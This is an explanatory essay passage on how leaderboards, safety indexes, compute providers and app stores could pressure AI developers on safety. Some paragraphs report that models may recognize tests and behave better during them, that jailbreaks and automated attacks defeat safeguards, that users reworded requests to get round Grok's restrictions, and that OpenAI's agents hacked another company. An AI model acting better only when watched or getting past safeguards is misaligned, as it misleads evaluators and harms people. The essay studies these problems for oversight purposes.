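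To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of it they used. The researchers tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained without Arena data beat a comparison model 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for the version with 30 percent Arena data and 49.9 percent for the one with 70 percent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena objected that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. But ArenaHard's rankings have closely matched the site's, so some of the advantage would probably carry over.

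Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says that if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a ranking before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

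But developers can still test several versions and withdraw any of them before release. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. The new rules mainly address the effect of luck on scores. Developers can still choose the version that voters like best, and Arena still gives them conversations from the private tests to help them improve their models. A safety ranking with the same rules would reward developers for finding the version that looked safest on the test.

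### Grading answers, companies and safeguards

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety test called AILuminate. The test sends a model prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons that could kill many people. A group of AI evaluators flags the answers that break the rules. MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test, so that developers can't train their models on them.

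Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* combines the results of the two safest small open models into a reference. If the reference gives bad answers to 2 percent of prompts, a model that gives bad answers to between 1 and 3 percent is "Good", and one that gives them to more than 6 percent is "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", is fixed, at less than 0.1 percent. If every developer became more careless and MLCommons updated its reference, a model could therefore get worse and keep its grade.

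AILuminate also has a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons found that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. But it removed the models' names from the draft results, as it does for all tests still in development, so buyers couldn't use the results to avoid the weakest models. MLCommons does not appear to have documented a case in which a developer improved a model because of a poor grade.

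The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies rather than their models' answers. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including outside testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies, each weighing the indicators as they saw fit.

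| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to counter competitive pressure by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its index attracts attention and may have made companies more open. The institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reports that five leading companies had joined the survey for the first time. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so companies can easily improve their grades by doing so.

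There is less evidence that the grades changed how companies develop AI. Meta had a D in the winter and then published a more detailed safety framework, which helped it rise from sixth place to fourth. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the law may explain Meta's improvement better than its earlier grade does. xAI also had a D in the winter, but it did not answer the next survey and fell to an F.

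Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic dropped its pledge between the two editions but kept its C+ and its first place. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic was still ahead on most other indicators. Because the index averaged so many indicators, giving up an important commitment had little effect on the grade.

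A newer, more narrowly focused ranking, presented in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models, so the evidence did not depend on what developers chose to report. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, but some attacks succeeded against the other two models. The estimated cost was more than 100 times higher for the strongest model than for the weakest.

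FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest model. It therefore also published a minimum standard of defenses that some developers already use. The ranking is four months old, and no developers seem to have publicly credited it with a change in their own safeguards.

### Rare failures and models that recognize tests

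The most serious failures are too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If a model gives no bad answers to AILuminate's 12,000 secret prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million such requests a year would give 25,000 bad answers. A host would need about 3 million tasks without a break-in to show that an AI agent breaks into outside computers less than once in a million tasks, and one task can take hours.

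The evaluators' mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If evaluators wrongly mark one good answer in 1,000 as bad, even a perfect model is at the limit for the top grade. MLCommons acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" from such errors, from the choice of prompts and from models that answer the same prompt differently each time. Its test also covers only single questions and answers, so it would not detect a model that becomes dangerous over a long conversation.

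Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In late 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest leading model. But the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Anthropic's own audit had found that the model tended toward "evaluation awareness", meaning that it sometimes noticed it was being tested. This makes a good score harder to trust, though it does not show that the ranking was wrong.

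Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in them. Its measured failure rate is 0.2 percent. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of cases and never recognizes a test scores five times worse, despite misbehaving half as often in real use. If developers choose the version with the best safety score, they may unintentionally choose the one best at spotting tests.

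### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score calculated from standard tests. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model, do no additional safety work, and report that safety had improved.

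If a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, adding it to a capability ranking would change little. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, capability accounts for 81 percent of the variation in safety scores. Most models would keep their places, and a developer that moved staff from safety to capability might even score higher on both.

The problem does not affect every safety test. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, launched a dashboard in late 2025 that ranks models separately on capability and risk. Its risk score averages six tests, including tests of resistance to jailbreaks, deliberate deception under pressure and harmful actions in text adventure games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability rankings but ninth on risk. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and ranked safest. In AILuminate's first results,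 Google's small Gemma 2 9B earned the same "Very Good" rating as the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A host could also predict each model's safety score from its capability, and count only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This resembles style control, but adjusts for capability instead of length. It has a similar weakness, because some safety may really come from capability. A model that understands requests better may also be better at recognizing dangerous ones, and the correction would remove credit for that.

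### Safety work that leaves no trace in the answers

Suppose two developers train identical models. One tests its model for three months and finds nothing wrong, while the other releases its model after a week. The two models will get the same result on every benchmark that scores answers, even though the first developer has strong evidence that its model is safe and the second was lucky. The first developer also reaches the leaderboard almost three months later.

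Tests before release can change what developers do. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers needed those test results whether or not a ranking counted them.

An index of company practices can take testing into account, and the Future of Life Institute found large gaps in it. No company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helped people do dangerous things, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to explain how outside testing related to internal use, so the others may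 not have tested any earlier.

This kind of index has the same weakness as Apple's privacy labels, since much of the evidence comes from the companies it grades. The institute says it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't always tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. For example, it had too little public information to judge how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft.

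The evidence may also be getting scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. Still, public grading evidently did not make companies keep improving their transparency.

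### What the hosts depend on

Arena began as an academic project and is now a company that raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and sells evaluations to AI developers. Developers also bring it unreleased models, which attract visitors to its public site, and in return they get an early score and data for improving the models. These relationships give Arena little reason to add a safety rule that would lower its best-known suppliers in the ranking.

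However, developers have less control over Arena than bond issuers have over rating agencies. Arena can test a model once it is public, and it states in its rules that it won't stop such a test after it has begun. A developer that disliked a safety rule could withhold its unreleased models and stop buying evaluations, but it could not easily keep a popular model out of the ranking.

MLCommons is a nonprofit association that relies on sponsors. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organizations whose staff have taken part in the group behind the AILuminate test. Universities and independent safety groups took part too. The developers' experts know a lot about how models fail, but they also have a say in a test of their employers' models. The developers would benefit from leaving out questions on which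 all of their models do badly.

The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel are volunteers, and the institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest. The institute itself leans toward stricter rules. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company could reject that proposal and still test its models carefully, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. The indicator probably did not change the grades much, because it is one of ten in its group and the institute does not give indicators fixed weights.

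Even an independent index may rest on evidence that developers paid for. The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer outside testers compensation, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish what they find. Testers need to be paid for long and difficult work. But if the developer can choose the tester, a tester who writes a harsh report may lose its next contract, just as a rating agency that gave a harsh rating could lose the job of rating the next bond.

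### A safety term in the main ranking

Separate safety tables are clear. A buyer who cares about jailbreaks can look up those results, and the host doesn't have to decide how to weigh safety against coding ability. But a developer can ignore a table that its customers don't read. When Gemini 3 Pro came first on capability and ninth on risk, Google could advertise its capability ranking and leave out its risk ranking.

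A term in the main ranking makes this harder. Suppose a host gives safety a weight of w in the overall score and gives capability the rest. If cutting corners adds a points to a model's capability score and takes b points off its measured safety score, the overall score falls only when

w > a/(a + b).

If a developer gains 3 points of capability and loses 27 points of safety, its overall score falls as long as safety has a weight above 10 percent. If the tests detect only a third of the damage, the safety score falls by 9 points and the weight has to exceed 25 percent. If the developer skipped months of testing and the model happens to answer just as well, the safety score doesn't fall, and the overall score rises at any safety weight below 100 percent.

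A safety term would therefore encourage safeguards against misuse more than a separate table would, since FAR.AI's results suggest that hosts can measure large differences between these safeguards. The nearest precedent is Artificial Analysis' penalty for guessing, which kept GPT-6 Astra from taking an outright lead. A safety term would not encourage testing that leaves no trace in a model's answers. It could even reduce such testing if developers moved staff from it to whatever the ranking measured.

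An average also lets a developer make up for weak safeguards with better coding. A host could prevent this by refusing to rank any model that falls below a minimum for safeguards, such as FAR.AI's. This would put pressure on the developers with the weakest safeguards, whose models attackers are most likely to use. It would also avoid relying on small differences between scores, where luck and gaming have the most influence.

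Hosts can also set conditions on developers' conduct. Arena already requires developers to keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days. It could also require them to publish a report from outside testers before a model enters the ranking, and the report would have to state how long the testers had and who paid them. A developer in a hurry would then have to finish some testing before it could advertise its rank. But Arena's visitors come to compare the newest models, and if Arena left one out for lack of a report, they could compare it on another site.

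## Cloud and compute providers

Compute providers are harder for developers to avoid than leaderboards, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized AI chips, which many developers rent. The company that owns the chips can cut off a customer before there is any model to rank or sell. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use this control over chips to enforce rules on AI. Governments already use banks and airlines in a similar way. Banks have to check who their customers are and help stop illicit payments, and airlines have to verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

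### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As securers, providers protect developers' models from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used their computers and how much. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether customers' work matches what they have declared. As enforcers, they limit or end customers' access.

| Role | What the provider can see or control | What it can't |
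|---|---|---|
| Securer | Its own buildings, hardware and network | How well the developer manages its passwords, staff and software |
| Record keeper | Names, payment details, locations, chips rented and hours used | The customer's code and data |
| Verifier | Who the customer is, what kind of job is running and roughly how much computing it takes | Which data went into a model, or which safety tests the developer ran |
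| Enforcer | Whether an account has access | Which model within an account breaks a rule |

Providers already do much of this for business reasons. They guard their data centers because customers want protection, and they keep records to bill them. Heim and colleagues judge that good cloud security, combined with good practice by the customer, stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government. The records would be most useful after an accident. For example, if an AI agent broke into another company's computers, the records could help investigators trace it to the company responsible.

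A provider can easily enforce its rules by closing an account, but without looking at a customer's code it can't shut down one dangerous model and leave the rest running. If a developer runs a reckless experiment and a chatbot with millions of users on the same account, closing the account stops both. The provider could instead give the customer fewer chips or slow its access while someone investigates.

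### What chip-hours reveal

Providers bill for chip-hours, meaning one chip used for one hour, and can convert them into an estimate of the computing a customer has done. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If a customer rents 40,000 of them for 90 days and they average 34 percent of that speed, the total is

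40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above this size. (Heim and colleagues' own estimate is higher, at around 60,000 chips.)

A customer's bill sets only an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have run many small ones. Power use and network traffic help distinguish the two cases. A large training run keeps its chips steadily busy, passes data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, programs used measurements like these to distinguish ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

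A program that flags frontier training runs may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are frontier training runs. If the program wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, it would raise about 500 false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and investigating only the doubtful cases.

A developer could try to hide a training run by disguising it as something else, but this wastes expensive computing power. It could also split the run between providers, much as money launderers split a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make splitting difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the training of its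 next model among more than ten providers. Few companies have enough chips to take part. The argument weakens if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

Providers can't tell from these measurements how much safety testing a developer has done, because testing a model means running it, which looks to them much like any other use. A provider might notice that a customer began serving a new model to the public a week after training ended, but a longer gap could reflect either careful testing or a marketing schedule. In the earlier formula, the captured share for skipped safety tests is therefore close to zero.

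Confidential computing may eventually help. Some AI chips contain a protected area where a program can run without the provider seeing it. The chip could certify that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a certain result, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully proved this technique in everyday operation. The certificate would also not show whether the test was any good, so a developer could choose an easy one.

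### Know-your-customer checks

The identity check, which banks call "know your customer", is the part of the proposal that has come closest to becoming law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government set a threshold of computing power and require providers to identify customers above it and report any that match a high-risk profile. The government would also need enough expertise to run the scheme, and would try to persuade other countries to adopt it.

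Controlling cloud access is arguably more flexible than controlling chip sales. Once a company ships a chip abroad, the government can't take it back or control its use, but a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time. Providers need to check more than a customer's name and credit card, because a front company can rent chips for someone else. Banks, for example, investigate who ultimately owns a business when they consider the customer risky.

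In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those that trained very capable models. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and policymakers concentrated on the narrower problem of Chinese companies renting American chips they could not legally buy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this was generally lawful, because US export controls covered sending a chip to another country but usually not using one remotely from abroad.

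A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes part of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows the center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Centers that already serve such companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

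Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier calculation, those chips would take 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer. The rule also counts linked data centers together, which stops an operator from dividing a customer's work among its own sites.

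Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported in January. The act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly instead of through chip exports. The bill had not become law as of mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

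These measures depend on who the customer is, not on how carefully it develops AI, so an American developer that skipped all its safety tests would still satisfy every one of them.

### Developers with their own data centers

Developers don't publish how much of their training runs on rented chips, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much of it a cloud rule would cover. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Meta and xAI have built very large ones. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. OpenAI long depended on Microsoft and now also uses dedicated sites, such as one in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates for it. Of these five leading American developers, three could therefore do most of their training without a cloud company. Oracle could in principle enforce a rule at Abilene, but a provider that has equipped a site for one customer can't easily replace that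 customer.

This coverage is more uneven than Spotify's. Spotify's rule applies to part of every record company's audience, but a cloud rule applies to nearly everything some developers do and almost nothing others do. In the earlier example, two developers that both cut corners earn $4 billion each. Suppose one rents from a provider that forces it to be careful, while the other trains on its own chips. The careful developer's earnings fall to $3 billion and the careless one's rise to $6 billion. The rule makes the renter safer, but it also rewards the rival and gives the renter a $1 billion-a-year incentive to build its own data centers.

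Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own computing power. Otherwise a developer could avoid those duties by calling its work "internal". Because these companies would be policing themselves, Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to inspect their sites directly and protect whistleblowers.

A developer that does rent could also look for another provider. It would need tens of thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them, and few companies can supply those at short notice. Moving from Nvidia's chips to the ones Google and Amazon design would also mean adapting software. A developer with a lead of only a few months could lose it while switching. The threat of refusal is serious in the short run, but developers can weaken it by signing with several providers in advance. Chinese companies seem to have prepared for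 the November rule in a similar way. A week before it took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to obtain capacity abroad.

### Providers with a stake in the race

The largest cloud companies also have financial reasons not to slow developers down. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owns part of Anthropic too. If a provider with a 27 percent stake imposed a rule that cost the developer $1 billion a year, it would bear $270 million of that loss, plus any lost rent.

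Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own models, so they compete with some of the developers they supply. If a provider were strict with a developer, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or using safety as a pretext to delay a rival's training run.

Heim and colleagues warn that when a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny and possibly limits on the partnerships. But even a provider with no stake in any developer earns more when developers race, because the developers rent more chips.

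### How stock exchanges profit from a race

Stock exchanges also sell equipment for a race that they could end. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) examines why exchanges have mostly chosen not to end it.

This race arises because exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering a share for $100.01 when public news makes it worth $100.05. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer, and other traders rush to accept it first. Whoever is a millionth of a second faster wins the 4 cents, although everyone saw the same news. Dealers lose some of these races, so they protect themselves by offering all investors slightly worse prices. Trading firms spend heavily on faster equipment, and each firm's spending mostly cancels out the others'. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that such races generate about a fifth of trading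 volume.

An exchange could end the race for speed by collecting orders over a very short interval and processing them together in an auction. Traders would compete on price, because being slightly faster would rarely matter. Like loudness normalization, the auction would remove the advantage without excluding anyone.

But exchanges earn much of their money from speed. They charge trading firms for faster data and for the right to place computers next to the exchange's own. They can't charge much for trading itself because investors can buy the same share on any exchange. The average fee is only $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. By contrast, only Nasdaq can sell space next to Nasdaq's computers. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main American exchange groups made between $675 million and $790 million from speed in 2015, and that the total had grown to at least $1.3 billion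 by 2022.

In their model, the first exchange to adopt auctions would attract investors with better prices and could charge them more for trading. Rivals would then copy it, trading fees would fall back to almost nothing, and no exchange would have any speed left to sell. An exchange therefore prefers to keep the old design if

rΠ ≤ F.

Here F is the exchange's yearly income from speed, Π is what it would earn per year as the only exchange with auctions, and r is the share of a permanent income's value that arrives before rivals catch up. If rivals need six months and the exchange discounts future income by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.05. An exchange that makes $300 million a year from speed would then switch to auctions only if it would earn more than $6 billion a year as the only one offering them. The exchanges face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, but in theirs cooperation keeps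 a wasteful race going.

IEX, an American exchange approved in 2016, did add a delay. It sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fiber, which takes 350 millionths of a second. This gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders before fast traders can exploit the outdated prices. IEX was a newcomer with no income from speed to protect, so its choice is consistent with the theory. The New York Stock Exchange's owner copied the delay on one of its smaller exchanges in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

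IEX has survived but handles only a few percent of American share trading. Budish and colleagues' model predicts far greater success for an exchange that ends the race. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because IEX's delay at first protected only some types of order, while auctions would protect them all.

Compute providers have even less to gain from restraining a race than exchanges do. The race in share trading costs investors money, and those investors are the exchanges' own customers, so an exchange can win business by protecting them. Most people endangered by a careless AI developer don't rent chips, so protecting them would win a compute provider little business. A small provider that imposed strict safety conditions would mainly attract developers that were already careful. Budish and colleagues think a modest push from regulators, such as a short period of protection from imitators,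 could persuade one exchange to change. A cloud company would probably need a stronger push because it could expect few new customers.

Providers have some interest in their customers' conduct. Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026. But a provider can guard against such attacks by improving its own security, without asking how carefully other companies test their models.

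### When cloud companies have cut customers off

In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network whose users had posted calls for violence around the time of the attack on the US Capitol. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The network stayed offline for about five weeks, until it found another host.

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services in September. It said it had not looked at the customer's content but had relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article. Microsoft could use its records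 to check the accusation, but it depended on journalists to raise it.

Both companies acted under public pressure, and neither risked a large part of its income. No cloud company appears to have cut off a frontier developer for neglecting safety. A developer that was cut off would find it harder than Parler did to replace its provider, because 40,000 connected AI chips are much harder to find than ordinary web servers. But the provider would lose one of its biggest customers.

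### Privacy, private power and flight abroad

Critics of cloud oversight worry that providers would learn sensitive information about their customers and pass it on. Usage records can reveal when a developer is training a new model and how large the model is, and some providers build competing models. Foreign customers may also fear the provider's government. Heim and colleagues mention that US authorities used surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services.

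The proposed scheme is deliberately narrow. It would cover only the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power, rely mostly on information that providers already hold, and leave customers' code and data alone. Providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits would protect ordinary customers well, but they would protect frontier developers less, because the records reveal those developers' plans.

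Giving a few large companies a say over who may develop AI could also concentrate power, and the cost of compliance might keep smaller providers out. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to providers that can support very large AI projects. They also recommend affordable technical tools for smaller companies and an appeals process. These safeguards are reasonable when a provider is carrying out a law. But Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could write AI safety conditions into their own terms of service. A developer that lost access under such terms might have as little recourse as Parler did.

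Developers and data centers could also move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. The November rule already uses chips as leverage, because it applies to overseas data centers that depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. That leverage will last only as long as other countries can't make comparable chips.

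Foreign data centers are also hard to monitor. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, over possible export violations. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company.

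### Checking certificates instead of models

Compute providers are best suited to duties that don't require them to evaluate a model. They can identify customers that rent large amounts of computing power, report very large training runs, and stop a run when legally ordered to. They are poorly placed to judge whether a model is safe, because chip-hours are a weak indicator of safety and the largest providers profit from lenient judgments.

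A provider could still help enforce someone else's judgment. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained the necessary approval. A regulator or independent auditor might also review a developer's safety work and issue a certificate, and the provider would only have to confirm that the certificate was genuine. This would be easiest before training, when the provider can withhold the chips. Before a release, the provider would also have to know whether the customer was running the approved model, which it can't currently tell without seeing the customer's code.

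The law would have to require the same certificate from developers that train in their own data centers, and a regulator would have to check it there. Otherwise Anthropic and OpenAI would face a condition that Google, Meta and xAI could largely avoid.

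## Distributors and large buyers

Google, Meta and xAI can train models without renting chips, but they still depend on other companies to reach many of their users. xAI's chatbot Grok, for example, is available as an iPhone app only because Apple accepts it in the App Store. A large enough customer has similar power, but may not use that power for safety. In 2026, the US Defense Department punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

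### What each channel asks of a model

| Channel | What it could demand before listing a model | What it demands today |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Evidence that the app refuses harmful requests, and outside tests of the model behind it | Compliance with content and privacy rules, which reviewers check for each version of the app |
| Cloud model catalogs | A minimum safety score or a report from independent testers | Mainly contract terms and security checks |
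| Hubs for downloadable models | Safety tests before upload, and identity checks for people who download risky models | An account and acceptance of the hub's content rules |
| Defaults on phones and in office software | Almost anything, because the company picks only a few suppliers | Terms in private contracts |

Most AI apps send the user's request to a model on the developer's servers. App store reviewers can type requests into the app and read the answers, but they can't inspect the model. The developer can also replace the model the day after the review without submitting a new version of the app. A cloud company is better placed to check models, because it runs many of the models in its catalog on its own machines and can test the exact version it sells.

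A hub such as Hugging Face lets users download the model itself. It scans uploaded files for malicious code and lets owners choose to approve each person who downloads their model, but it doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. A hub that wanted test results would have to ask for them before the upload, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

Companies that build a model into a product people already use have the strongest bargaining position. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for a new version of its Siri assistant, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Office uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a company could ask a supplier for months of outside testing, and has reason to, because customers will blame it if the assistant does something terrible. But neither Apple nor Microsoft appears to have published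 any conditions on how its suppliers test their models.

### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Both large app stores prohibit them. Google bans apps "that claim to undress people or see through clothing", and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". However, in January 2026 the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualized images of women without their consent (*TTP Report*, 2026).

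People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. The download figure overstates the misuse, because some of the apps are general image editors that most people probably use for other things. At their usual commission of 15 to 30 percent, Apple and Google together would have received between $18 million and $35 million of the revenue. That is a trivial sum for either company, so inattention is a more likely explanation for the lapse than greed.

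Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reported that Apple had removed 24 apps after the investigation and Google had suspended several. It also found that the stores had rated some of the apps suitable for children, including DreamFace, which was rated 13 and up in Google's store and 9 and up in Apple's.

Campaign for Accountability reported in April that, despite the removals, the stores were still approving some nudify apps and sometimes led people to them through search and advertisements. Searching for "nudify" or "undress" could bring up the apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Senator Jon Ossoff had written to Apple about these apps two weeks earlier. His office's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) quotes a middle school student who said classmates were afraid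 to come to school after fake nudes of students circulated there.

Google said it investigates reported violations and takes "appropriate action", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. That policy leaves much of the searching to outsiders, even though this kind of misuse is far easier to detect than fingerprinting. A reviewer only has to give the app a test photo and look at the result. A small nonprofit was able to do this, and the stores could have caught nearly all of these apps the same way.

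### Apple's threat to remove Grok

In early January 2026, X users had Grok produce many sexualized images of real people, including children, and shared them on X. Advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their app stores. Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján made the same request and wanted the apps kept out until Elon Musk, who controls both, had dealt with the problem. In their letter, which Wyden's office published, the senators pointed out that the stores had removed other apps quickly.

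Apple said nothing publicly but pressured Musk's companies in private. It described this in a January 30 letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store over deepfake nudes* (2026), Apple found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines and asked for a plan to improve content moderation. It rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After another round of changes, Apple accepted those to X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok that it judged substantially improved.

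During those weeks, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries. Apple's threat probably contributed to these changes, but the country-level blocks look more like a response to national laws and regulators, because Apple applies much the same guidelines everywhere. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

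Google doesn't seem to have given a similar account of what it did about the two apps.

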